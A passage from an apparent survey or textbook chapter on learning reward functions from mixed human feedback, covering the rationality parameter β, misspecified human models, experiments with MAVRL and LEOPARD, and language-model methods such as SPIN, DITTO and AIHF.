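Researchers have often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every feedback type. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, examine how much this worsens reward learning. They give three propositions about a learner whose β may be wrong.

The first proposition states that if a person always picks the best option, the true reward function has the highest likelihood, whatever β the learner assumes. The proof relies on the person's choice having the highest reward under the true function, and on multiplication by β not changing which reward is highest. But this ignores the denominator of the noisy-choice formula, and the proposition is not true in general. For example, when a perfect customer with w = 1 says that B is better than C, w = 0 has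 a higher likelihood than w = 1 at every finite β above zero, because it makes the reward gap between B and C larger.

Under the true reward function, the better of two options always has at least a one-half probability of being chosen, so a correct comparison can at most halve the probability assigned to that function.

According to the second proposition, the learner becomes more confident as β increases, but the proof covers only the two extremes. At β = 0, every reward function gives the feedback the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. As β approaches infinity, the likelihood falls to zero for every reward function under which the person's choice was not the best. Confidence does not always rise steadily between these extremes. After the customer says that C is better than B, the probability that w = 4 rises from 58% at β = 0.5 to 81% at β = 1 and almost 100% at β = 4.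 But if w could only be 0 or 1, the statement that B is better than C would favour w = 0 slightly at β = 1 and not at all as β approached infinity.

The third proposition explains most of the damage. If the person picks a worse option, the likelihood of the true reward function shrinks exponentially as β increases. The proof needs one step. The denominator includes the best option, so the likelihood is at most

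exp(−β × gap), where the gap is the reward of the best option minus that of the chosen one.

Suppose a customer with w = 4 mistakenly says that B is better than C, when C is actually 1 point better. Under the true value of w, this answer has a likelihood of 27% at β = 1, 2% at β = 4 and 0.005% at β = 10. A learner that assumes β = 10 would therefore almost rule out the true value after one small mistake. If it assumed too low a β, it would stay closer to its prior and need more feedback.

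*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that some wrong assumptions about a person's options (the choice set) do much more harm than others, so a designer who is unsure of those options can choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

Other types of feedback can sometimes make up for an overestimated β in one type. Baur and colleagues simulated people who compared trajectories almost at random (β = 0.01), but set β to 5 in MAVRL. With all four feedback types, MAVRL kept 90% of its usual performance on two grids. With comparisons alone, it kept 79% on one and 25% on the other. The other types made up for less of the error when the overestimated β was for demonstrations. With a true β of 0.1 and an assumed β of 10, MAVRL kept only 38% and 50% of its performance, even with the other three types intact.

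On these grids, MAVRL had one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Because the published objective averages within each feedback type, that one demonstration could count as much as all 64 comparisons combined, which may partly explain the damage.

### Calibrating β on a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by giving people a reward function and asking them to give feedback as if it described their own preferences. For example, red tiles might earn 3 points and blue tiles lose 1. Because the learner knows the reward of every option, β is the only unknown. The learner chooses the β that makes the feedback most likely under the noisy-choice formula.

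If every question is a comparison with the same gap, β is easy to estimate by hand. A customer who picks the better route in 15 of 20 comparisons, each with a gap of 2 points, has an estimated β of ln(15 ÷ 5) ÷ 2, or about 0.55. But if the customer gets all 20 right, a higher β always fits better and the estimate goes to infinity. Without an upper limit or a prior on β, a short run of perfect answers would produce the overconfidence that calibration is meant to prevent.

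Ghosal and colleagues used four random reward functions and five pieces of feedback on each, separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. With simulated noisy teachers, the estimates were off by only about 0.05 on average. The learner then received five new pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function on a 10-by-10 grid with four colours of tile.

A learner using the fitted β did about as well as one that knew the true β. A default of β = 1 led to much worse behaviour when the teacher was noisier than this value implies, but to little loss when the teacher was more reliable. Underestimating β is therefore safer than overestimating it. However, when β was too low, the estimated reward values were less accurate, even though behaviour on the grid was still good. Underestimating β can also lead a robot to ask the wrong kind of question.

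### Teachers with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three kinds of biased demonstrator:

- Short-sighted teachers give too little weight to later rewards.
- Extreme-focused teachers judge a trajectory largely by its most rewarding moment.
- Optimistic teachers overestimate the chance that a risky move will turn out well. The same model also covers pessimists, who underestimate it.

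Fitting β helped with the first two, although the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. Regret is 0 for the best possible behaviour and 1 for random behaviour. When a teacher was both short-sighted and extreme-focused, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with full knowledge of the biases, with standard errors of about 0.1. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted comparisons, but made no significant difference for short-sighted stops. A study with seven people found that fitting β helped with real demonstrations.

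With optimistic demonstrators, a fitted β was no better than the default, partly because the best-fitting β varied widely between reward functions, so a value calibrated on one did not work well for others. The best-fitting β hardly varied for short-sighted teachers.

A stable β doesn't guarantee that the learner can identify the true reward. When teachers were extremely short-sighted, the noisy-choice model fitted their behaviour well, but about equally well under every reward function. For example, if the rug lies at the end of every route and a customer thinks only about the first minute, the customer's choices carry no information about w. With extreme optimists and pessimists, every reward function fitted about equally badly. No value of β let the learner identify the true reward in either case.

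*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm done by biases with the harm done by not knowing about them. When the learner was given the correct type of bias, the accuracy of its inferences varied only moderately from one bias to another. Wrongly assuming that the person was rational but noisy, with β = 10, did far more harm. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away, and the learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more. A β of 10 also assumes little noise, so a lower value might have reduced the harm.

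### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Careful calibration is of little use if small errors in the model of the person can ruin the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that they can when the feedback is demonstrations in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like in every state. The actions in the dataset are this person's most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

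The construction changes the person's behaviour only in a tiny interval around each action in the dataset. This barely changes their overall behaviour, but the learner is trained only on those actions. A real person is unlikely to have quirks that match the dataset so precisely.

Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the person's true and assumed behaviour.

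The divergence is the KL divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. The result requires each action's log probability to be concave in the reward's parameters, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once an action starts becoming less likely as a parameter rises, it must not become more likely again. Route B behaves this way, becoming more likely and then less likely as w increases. But Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where the condition fails.

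For short-sighted people, the upper limit on the divergence depends on the error in the assumed discount factor. This limit is very loose in long tasks. With four possible moves, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, the limit is 720.

The experiments were more reassuring than the bound. The researchers collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a network to imitate them. They then gradually changed the learner's model of the player from a near-perfect one to this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and they found no sign that a small mistake in the model could cause a large one in the reward. However, the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler than most things people want.

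### Estimating β without an assigned reward

Calibration assumes that people are as reliable when acting on an assigned reward as when acting on their own. A customer who pretends to care about a rug may steer less carefully than one who owns it. Assigning a reward is also hard when the task is to judge whether an answer is tactful. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this problem but cite a driving simulator in which a similar approach worked.

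Alternatively, they suggest treating β as another unknown and averaging over it. Suppose the delivery robot considers β = 0.5 and β = 4 equally likely for the customer's demonstration, and likewise for the comparison. For each w, it averages the likelihood of each piece of feedback over the two values of β and multiplies the averages. The posterior is 5% for w = 0, 27% for w = 1 and 68% for w = 4. The feedback also lowers the probability that the customer's demonstration was careful (β = 4) from 50% to 18%. These results depend heavily on the two values of β the robot started with. More feedback would reduce that dependence, as long as the scale of the reward is fixed.

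Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, infer reliability and reward together from comparisons of language-model answers. In their model, β depends on the context x, such as facts about the person answering:

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ₁ψ₁(x) + γ₂ψ₂(x) + …

The researcher chooses the functions ψ, and the learner estimates the coefficients γ. The first term has no coefficient, which fixes the scale of the reward. β(x) can be negative for people who tend to prefer the worse answer.

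Finding the best reward is straightforward if β is known, as is finding β if the reward is known, but the problem of finding both at once can have several false solutions. The method therefore alternates between improving the reward a little and improving β. The proof that this works requires a starting point close enough to the true values. In the formula, x could also record the feedback type, but the published method uses only comparisons.

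Other recent methods also vary β within one feedback type. Merker and colleagues give each question a separate β for each feature of the reward. A β of zero means the person ignores that feature when answering. The robot sets these values before asking, based on what it expects the person to pay attention to, rather than estimating them.

Horter, Markham and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for every comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the answer the person chose reflects a cognitive bias, such as clinging to a first impression. Then

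β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a comparison with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. Because D depends on the chosen answer and not just on the question, someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps a high β.

They tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 biases, with training data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. The resulting model answered 67.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before training. With β fixed at either 0.1 or 1, accuracy fell to about 1.7%. This is what one would expect if β acts as a weight, because giving every comparison the same β only rescales the reward, and the model still learns to prefer the biased answers that won most of the comparisons.

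The gain depended on how reliably the language model detected each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the model detected at least 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four it detected little better than chance. The method also needed some questions with known correct answers to choose k and θ. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to select which of people's stated preferences to discount risks being paternalistic.

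## How much combining helps in experiments

To show that mixing feedback types helps in itself, an experiment has to hold the total amount of feedback fixed, so that each rating replaces a comparison. Suppose a robot learns a better reward function from 100 comparisons and 100 ratings than from the 100 comparisons alone. Another 100 comparisons might have helped just as much as the ratings did.

The two designs help a company decide whether to add ratings it already has to its comparisons, and which mixture of feedback from the next hour of annotation would improve the reward function most. Combining kinds of feedback usually helps when it increases the total amount of feedback, but much less reliably when the total stays the same.

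### When the combined learner gets more feedback

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three simulated grids and three standard control tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Lunar Lander. On each grid, the combined learner received 385 pieces of feedback, while each single-type learner received only the pieces of its own type, which for the demonstrations-only learner meant one demonstration.

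In maps of the learned rewards, each type of feedback left a recognisable pattern, though the amounts of feedback differed somewhat. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but little information elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but could give a high reward to squares the robot merely passed through often. Ratings reliably identified the goal but not the rewards around it, and stops marked the dangerous areas without showing where to go instead.

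The scores below are averages over ten runs. A policy trained on the true reward scores about 100, and a random one scores 0.

| Task | Best single type | Average of separate models | MAVRL with all four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 55 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95 | 94 | 100 |
| Grid with traps | 78 | 47 | 95 |
| CartPole | 100 | not tested | 100 |
| Acrobot | 100 | not tested | 98 |
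| Lunar Lander | 116 | 60 | 94 |

MAVRL with all four types beat the best single type on every grid. On Lunar Lander it did worse than demonstrations alone, although it had the same 32 demonstrations plus 768 other pieces of feedback. With exact inference and correct likelihoods, extra feedback should rarely do harm, so the loss probably comes from MAVRL's approximations or from how it weights the types. (Scores above 100 are possible because the policy trained on the true reward was only approximately optimal.)

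Baur and colleagues tried averaging separate reward models on four tasks, and on all four the average did worse than the model trained on the best single feedback type. Metz and colleagues had more mixed results with averaging. They simulated six feedback types in ten environments: six walking, running or swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving tasks. Each type supplied 10,000 items, so the average of all six models drew on 60,000.

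The average matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, but in Walker2d, a walking task, it was no better than the typical single type and sometimes worse. The average never clearly beat the best type, even with six times as much feedback. Matching the best type is still useful, because a developer doesn't know in advance which type that will be. Descriptions of groups of situations worked best overall, but demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. In preliminary trials, averaging a selection of the models worked better than averaging all six.

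### When the total is fixed

In another test, Baur and colleagues gave every learner the same budget, 256 pieces of feedback for Lunar Lander and 64 for each of the other tasks. They used an automatic search to decide how to split the budget between types of feedback.

| Task | Best single type | Best pair of types | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 62 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70 | 88 | 53 |
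| Grid with traps | 75 | 76 | 46 |
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Acrobot | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 116 | 101 | 112 |

The advantage of using all four types has disappeared. On two of the grids, the combined learner now does much worse than the best single type. One pair does very well on the cliff grid, but the best of six pairs will look good partly by luck. On the sparse grid, the gap between the best pair and the best single type is 18 points, with standard errors of 8 and 11 for the two scores.

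Nearly every learner solved CartPole and Acrobot, so those tasks provide little evidence about whether combining feedback types helps. Baur and colleagues write that combinations match or outperform the best single feedback type on the control tasks, but demonstrations alone scored slightly higher than any combination on Lunar Lander.

The search could have given almost the whole budget to the best type, which should have made the combined learner about as good as that type. Although the search scored each split by the true reward, it didn't find one that good on two grids. This suggests that the search was noisy, or that small amounts of the other types still had too much influence. Baur and colleagues warn in their code release that retraining a single run from scratch can give a noticeably different score, although the averages are more stable.

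A budget of 64 items also treats a full demonstration as equal to a single rating. Brown, Ek and Mullins avoid this in their tests of LEOPARD. For each task, they found how many comparisons or how many demonstrations the method needed to do moderately well, then gave a mixture half of each amount. This budget measures feedback by how much it helps the method learn, but doesn't account for how long a person would take to give it.

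They used four tasks with 16 runs each. Half Cheetah and Ant are simulated running robots, and in Cliff Walking the robot has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. These are the final true rewards, where higher is better:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
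| Comparisons and positive demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Combining comparisons with positive demonstrations worked better than positive demonstrations alone on two tasks and worse on the other two. None of the four differences is more than twice its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. But the combination never did much worse than demonstrations alone, while comparisons alone failed completely in Cliff Walking, where a robot that avoids both the cliff and the goal for all 250 steps would score −250.

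Replacing some of the positive demonstrations with negative ones clearly hurt performance in Half Cheetah and Ant. In Cliff Walking, this mix of demonstrations got the best score, perhaps because falling off is the main mistake to avoid. It scored 883 in the paper's table of final scores, against 514 for the full mixture, although the paper's text says the full mixture did best. The Cliff Walking figures leave out runs with extremely low rewards, which were 3 of the 16 runs with positive demonstrations alone and 2 of the 16 with comparisons added, so both methods were less reliable than their averages suggest.

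LEOPARD did far better than two earlier ways of combining comparisons and demonstrations. The first learns a reward from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. With its best training setting, it scored 1,540 in Half Cheetah and −766 in Ant. The second, which adds comparisons to adversarial imitation learning, scored 25 in Half Cheetah and 150 in Ant.

These gaps are evidence about how to combine feedback, but only weak evidence about whether to combine it. The first stage of the two-stage method, given the full number of demonstrations and no comparisons, scored higher on all four tasks than the complete method, which used comparisons in place of half the demonstrations. In Ant, the first stage alone reached 1,780.

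Mehta and Losey found the clearest gain from combining types of feedback while keeping the total number of interactions fixed. They simulated 15 people teaching a robot arm to carry coffee, either close to a table or around a laptop. Each person had six interactions with the robot, split evenly across one, two or all three of demonstrations, corrections and rankings. The robot learned better motions from all three types than from any of the other six arrangements (p < 0.05).

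Timing accounts for some of the differences between arrangements. The simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot updated its reward, while each correction responded to what the robot had just learned. Mehta and Losey think this is why corrections worked better than demonstrations. But timing can't easily explain why two of each type of feedback worked better than six corrections.

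With so few interactions, though, mixing types may have helped only in ways that more feedback of a single type would have matched.

### A more accurate reward can produce worse behaviour

These experiments mostly evaluate a learned reward function by how well the policy trained on it performs. Measuring how closely the function matches the true one often gives a different result. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two measures. The learned rewards for Ant correlated highly with the true reward, but the resulting policies performed much worse than the expert. For Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the policies were nearly as good as the expert even though the correlation was low.

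In the example of the building with the depot and the hall, the original and shaped rewards for the four moves have a correlation of only 0.45, but the robot goes through the hall under both. If a learner estimates −2.9 instead of −5 for going directly to the customer and gets the other three rewards exactly right, its rewards have a correlation of 0.96 with the original ones, but the robot takes the direct route, which is 2 points worse.

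Baur and colleagues measure accuracy with the EPIC distance, which ignores shaping, scale and added constants. It is 0 for equivalent reward functions and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. When the combined learner had more feedback, its distances on the three grids were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.52, compared with 0.59, 0.41 and 0.62 for the most accurate single type of feedback. So combining feedback types improved the learned reward function, but a distance of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.46.

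In the equal-budget test on the grid with traps, combining all four feedback types produced the most accurate reward of the eleven combinations tested, with an EPIC distance of 0.48. But the policy trained on that reward scored only 46, while the best policy trained on a single type scored 75. Shaping can't explain the gap, because EPIC ignores shaping. The remaining errors must have been in places that mattered for choosing a route, like the error in the direct move above.

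### Faulty feedback and changed environments

Even if combining doesn't raise the average score, it might protect the learner when one source is bad. Besides the unreliable comparisons and demonstrations described earlier, Baur and colleagues tried noisy ratings, people who were much slower to press stop, and all four faults at once. The table gives the share of its normal score that the combined learner kept:

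| What was wrong | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Ratings | 100% | 100% | 105% |
| Stops | 100% | 90% | 105% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four | 43% | 50% | 56% |

Only bad demonstrations did serious damage. On the cliff and sparse grids, they alone did about as much harm as all four faults together. The figures are uncertain because each comes from ten runs, and the scores with bad demonstrations have standard errors of up to 17 points.

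On those two grids, the combined learner with bad demonstrations scored lower than a learner given sound feedback of any one of the other three types. Someone who suspected the demonstrations would have done better to discard them and use just one of the other types. Combining therefore protects against a bad source only if the learner can discount that source, which it can't do if it wrongly treats the demonstrations as careful.

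Metz and colleagues added noise to one feedback type at a time and found that descriptions were the most robust, while the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections. They suggest the noise stops the model from learning too much from pairs that are almost equally good.

A learned reward can also fail when the environment changes. Baur and colleagues kept the learned rewards fixed, changed how each environment worked and trained new policies. On two grids, they made the robot's moves randomly go astray more often. In Acrobot, they made the two parts of the pendulum unequal, and in Lunar Lander, they strengthened gravity and wind. On the grids and in Acrobot, rewards learned from all four types of feedback together held up better than most rewards learned from a single type. In Lunar Lander,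 rewards learned from demonstrations alone did at least as well as the combined ones.

They also tested a policy that imitated the demonstrations, and it performed much worse in the new conditions. This supports learning a reward function, which the robot can use to retrain when conditions change, but it isn't evidence for using several types of feedback.

### Feedback from real people

In all the simulations above, the feedback came from one true reward function, either directly or through an expert policy trained on it, so the simulated demonstrator and judge always had the same goal. Even the faulty feedback in the MAVRL tests expressed the right goal, though unreliably. These experiments can therefore show whether one feedback type fills gaps left by another, but not what happens if a customer's demonstrations and comparisons point to different goals. Baur and colleagues leave systematic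 biases, inconsistencies and context-dependent judgements for future work.

Mehta and Losey tested their method with 15 people and a real robot arm. Five people taught the arm to carry a cup close to a table, five taught it to keep away from the user, and five taught it to scoop and pour. Each person taught one task using four learning methods in varying order, with six interactions per method. Their method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, while another received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

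The other two methods could learn from both demonstrations and corrections, but every participant gave them six demonstrations. After the first two demonstrations, the robot's behaviour was so far from the task that participants preferred to show the whole motion again instead of correcting it.

The new method came closer to the ideal motion than all three alternatives when the robot had to keep away from the user. On the other two tasks, it clearly beat two of the alternatives but not the third, behavioural cloning with human interventions. Participants judged that the robot learned better with the new method than with any of the others, but they did not find it easier to teach. Their answers about whether they liked giving different types of feedback hardly differed between methods. The new method took about 10 minutes from teaching to finished motion, while two of the alternatives took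 more than 15, which may have affected people's preferences.

The study shows that people can teach a robot with this method, but not how much mixing types of feedback helped. No participant used the new method with six demonstrations or six corrections, so the advantage could come from the learning algorithm rather than the mixture.

The participants also had an assigned task, which gave the researchers an ideal motion to measure against. More recent studies do the same. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people saw a robot arm's current motion beside the ideal one and corrected the robot in words. The researchers then combined these corrections with expert demonstrations, and the robot learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. The corrections and demonstrations came from different people, but both were aimed at a reward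 the researchers had chosen.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people watched a robot arm act on a faulty reward and gave three new demonstrations per task. The researchers added these to a fixed initial set and scored the result against a known true reward. *CRED* (2026) used the instructions for its comparisons to define the true reward, for example by telling people that routes over grass might use more energy.

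Assigning people a goal lets researchers measure how far the robot falls short of it, but also removes much of the disagreement that people's own goals might produce. Even with an assigned goal, people don't judge behaviour exactly as a simulated teacher does. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, eight people rated trajectories of two simulated robots. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards, but policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ratings.

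*Residual Reward Models* describes a case where people's choices departed further from the true reward. Five volunteers compared pairs of clips with each clip's true reward displayed above it. In one kind of pair, most of them chose the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A benchmark that scores policies by the true reward would count those choices as mistakes, even if they showed exactly how the volunteers wanted the robot to move.

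## Treating human-written text as better than model output

Developers of a language model can use the same human-written answer twice. They first train the model to imitate it, then have the model answer the same prompt and label the human answer as the better of the two. Nobody has to judge these comparisons, so a handful of written answers can supply thousands of them, but the labels are correct only if the human answer is better. LEOPARD similarly ranks demonstrations of a task above the robot's own attempts.

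### The usual pipeline

After pre-training on a huge collection of text, a chatbot usually goes through three more stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers. Training raises the probability it gives to each of them.
2. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot on that reward, with the usual penalty for drifting, here measured from the fine-tuned model.

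The reward model is never trained on the written answers as demonstrations. They affect the result only by setting the starting point for reinforcement learning and the policy that the penalty keeps it close to. With few comparisons, the reward model may be poor even though the written answers contain plenty of evidence about what people want.

### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that needs no comparisons from people. It starts with a fine-tuned model and works in rounds. In each round, the current model answers the prompts from the fine-tuning data, and a new model learns from the difference between those answers and the ones in the data.

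The loss comes from combining two goals. The first is a scoring function f that gives the written answer a higher score than the sample. SPIN minimises the average of

loss = log(1 + exp(−(f(written) − f(sample)))),

which is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the written answer wins.

The second goal is a new model whose answers score well on f without moving too far from the old model. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best new model is

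p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × exp(f(answer) ÷ λ).

Solving this for f gives

f(answer) = λ × log(p_new(answer) ÷ p_old(answer)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other. Substituting f into the loss leaves only the two language models:

loss = log(1 + exp(−λ × [log(p_new(written) ÷ p_old(written)) − log(p_new(sample) ÷ p_old(sample))])).

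SPIN therefore needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more probable the new model makes it than the old model did. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train a language model on ordinary comparisons, also replaces the reward model with this kind of score.

Training stops once the model gives every answer exactly as often as people do. At that point, for any two different answers, each is equally likely to have come from a person or the model. Scoring one above the other lowers the loss when a person wrote that answer but raises it by more when the model did, so the best choice is to leave the model unchanged. Chen and colleagues also prove that if the model doesn't yet match the human-written answers, some value of λ allows further improvement.

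To see one update, suppose customers ask a delivery company's chatbot where their parcel is, and there are only three possible answers. If training finds the best f in each round, an answer's score is the logarithm of how often people give it divided by how often the model does. With λ = 2, the probabilities change like this:

| Answer | People | Model at the start | Score in round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
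|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery time | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| The delivery time and an apology | 30% | 30% | 0 | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| Only an apology | 10% | 50% | −1.61 | 26% | 17% | 13% |

With λ = 1 the model would match people after one round, but with λ = 0.5 it would overshoot and give the first answer 85% of the time.

SPIN's scores shrink as the model improves, and all reach zero once its output matches human-written text, because they measure how the current model's output differs from that text rather than how good an answer is. To get a lasting reward function from SPIN, a developer has to compare the final model with the starting model.

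Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a small model, with 7 billion parameters, using 50,000 prompts from a dataset on which the model had already trained. Four rounds of SPIN raised its average score on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32. Training the model for longer to imitate the written answers added less than 1 point. By the second round, the SPIN model scored higher than one trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

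In one example, a user asked how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The fine-tuned model made up exact percentages, including 55% by car. The answer in the dataset began with a disclaimer about lacking access to current data. After one round of SPIN, the model also gave a general description without figures.

A person would be unlikely to write that they had no access to current data. Chen and colleagues describe the target answers as human, but the dataset, UltraChat200k, consists of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that a small model can improve when it is trained to prefer a stronger model's text over its own, but it doesn't show that human text should be treated the same way.

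### DITTO

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, use the same idea to teach a model how one particular person writes, from fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the person's examples.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each example's prompt.
3. Add them to a ranking: the person's examples > current samples > samples from the previous round > … > the first samples.
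4. Draw comparisons from the ranking and train on them with DPO.
5. Go back to step 2.

In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair an example with a current sample, 20% pair an example with an older sample, and 10% pair samples from different rounds. With seven examples and ten samples per example in each round, four rounds would yield 280 comparisons of the first two kinds combined and 4,200 of the third.

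DITTO ranks later samples above earlier ones, which assumes that the model improves every round. Shaikh and colleagues don't guarantee this, and in their own test performance dipped slightly in the second round before rising again. After more than six rounds it got worse, probably because the model was overfitting. Removing the comparisons between rounds lowered DITTO's average win rate against other methods only from 70.1% to 68.1%. Drawing all the samples from the start of training lowered it to 57.3%, and using the previous round's model as the reference, as SPIN does, instead of a fixed model lowered it to 45.8%.

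In the main test, Shaikh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven texts by each of 20 authors and had GPT-4 judge which outputs sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods. Plain fine-tuning won 65%, GPT-4 with the same examples in its prompt won 59%, and SPIN won 57%.

They then had 16 people give four example emails each and compare new emails without knowing which method had written them:

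| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person had refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no examples | 27.3% |

One of the researchers judged 500 pairs of emails to test whether participants could have got the same result by comparing samples instead of writing emails. When both emails in each pair came from the original model, the comparisons produced no improvement, presumably because neither email sounded like the researcher. When they came from a model already fine-tuned on the researcher's four emails, matching DITTO still took more than 500 comparisons. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that comparisons can't teach a style that never appears in the samples.

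DITTO models also lost some of their general abilities. When asked to write a program, they often replied that they didn't know how to code. DITTO stores what it learns in a small add-on to the model, so developers can switch it off for other tasks. Doing so eliminated the problem.

### Training one reward on demonstrations and comparisons

SPIN and DITTO can do without anyone's comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, train a single reward model on written answers and comparisons together. Their method, AIHF, maximises

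w₁ × log-likelihood of the written answers + log-likelihood of the comparisons.

AIHF uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood for comparisons. For human-written answers, it uses the noisy-choice likelihood, with every possible answer in the choice set and an adjustment for how probable each answer was under the initial model. The sum over all those answers is too large to compute, so AIHF estimates its effect from samples. Each training step makes a human-written answer more likely by raising its reward and lowering the reward of an answer generated by the current model. Reinforcement learning then adapts the model to the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

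The written answer is again compared with a sample, but the likelihood assumes only that people write high-reward answers more often than low-reward ones, other things being equal, not that the written answer is better. If the model gives each answer as often as people do, the increases and decreases in each answer's reward cancel out on average.

Li and colleagues use small examples to show what joint training changes. Suppose two answers are equally good. Of 100 people who write an answer, 50 write each one, and in ten comparisons the first answer happens to win six times. The usual pipeline multiplies the odds from the two stages, 1 to 1 and 6 to 4, so the chatbot gives the first answer 60% of the time. AIHF in effect pools the data:

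(50 + 6) ÷ (100 + 10) = 51%.

Ten noisy comparisons can't outweigh a hundred written answers. The figures are the same if ten people split 6 to 4 in the answers they write and 100 comparisons split evenly.

Pooling does worse than the usual pipeline when people are better at judging answers than at writing them. Suppose 70 of 100 writers answer a question correctly, and the correct answer wins 95 of 100 comparisons. By the same formulas, the usual pipeline would produce a chatbot that is right 98% of the time, but AIHF's would be right only 82.5% of the time, because it averages the writers' 70% with the raters' 95%. A smaller w₁ would bring the result closer to 95%.

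On a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons, AIHF averaged 64.75 on the six tests that Chen and colleagues used. DPO scored 63.19, SPIN 60.35 and the starting model 59.46. More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO came from the truthfulness test. In a simpler variant, which adds the ordinary imitation loss to DPO, the average rose from 63.46 to 64.28 as w₁, the weight on the written answers, fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. These differences are small. Because imitation losses add up over every word of an answer, even a tiny w₁ can matter.

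The reward model trained on both sources picked the better answer in 72.6% of test pairs, compared with 71.2% for one trained on comparisons alone. The whole gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on chat questions fell slightly.

In an experiment with a smaller model, written answers partly made up for a shortage of comparisons. AIHF's outputs scored 1.17 with 5,000 comparisons and 1.19 with 10,000, as rated by another reward model, while the usual pipeline's outputs scored 0.71 and 0.90.

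The demonstrations in these experiments were not really human-written either. The larger model trained on UltraChat200k, and the smaller one trained on answers that raters had preferred but another language model had written. Li and colleagues also tested AIHF on simulated robots, using demonstrations from an expert policy and comparisons between weaker policies, so the demonstrations were better by design.

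### Inverse reinforcement learning from written answers

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues explained that AIHF becomes the usual pipeline if its objective gives the written answers zero weight. If the comparisons get zero weight instead, what remains is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations alone.

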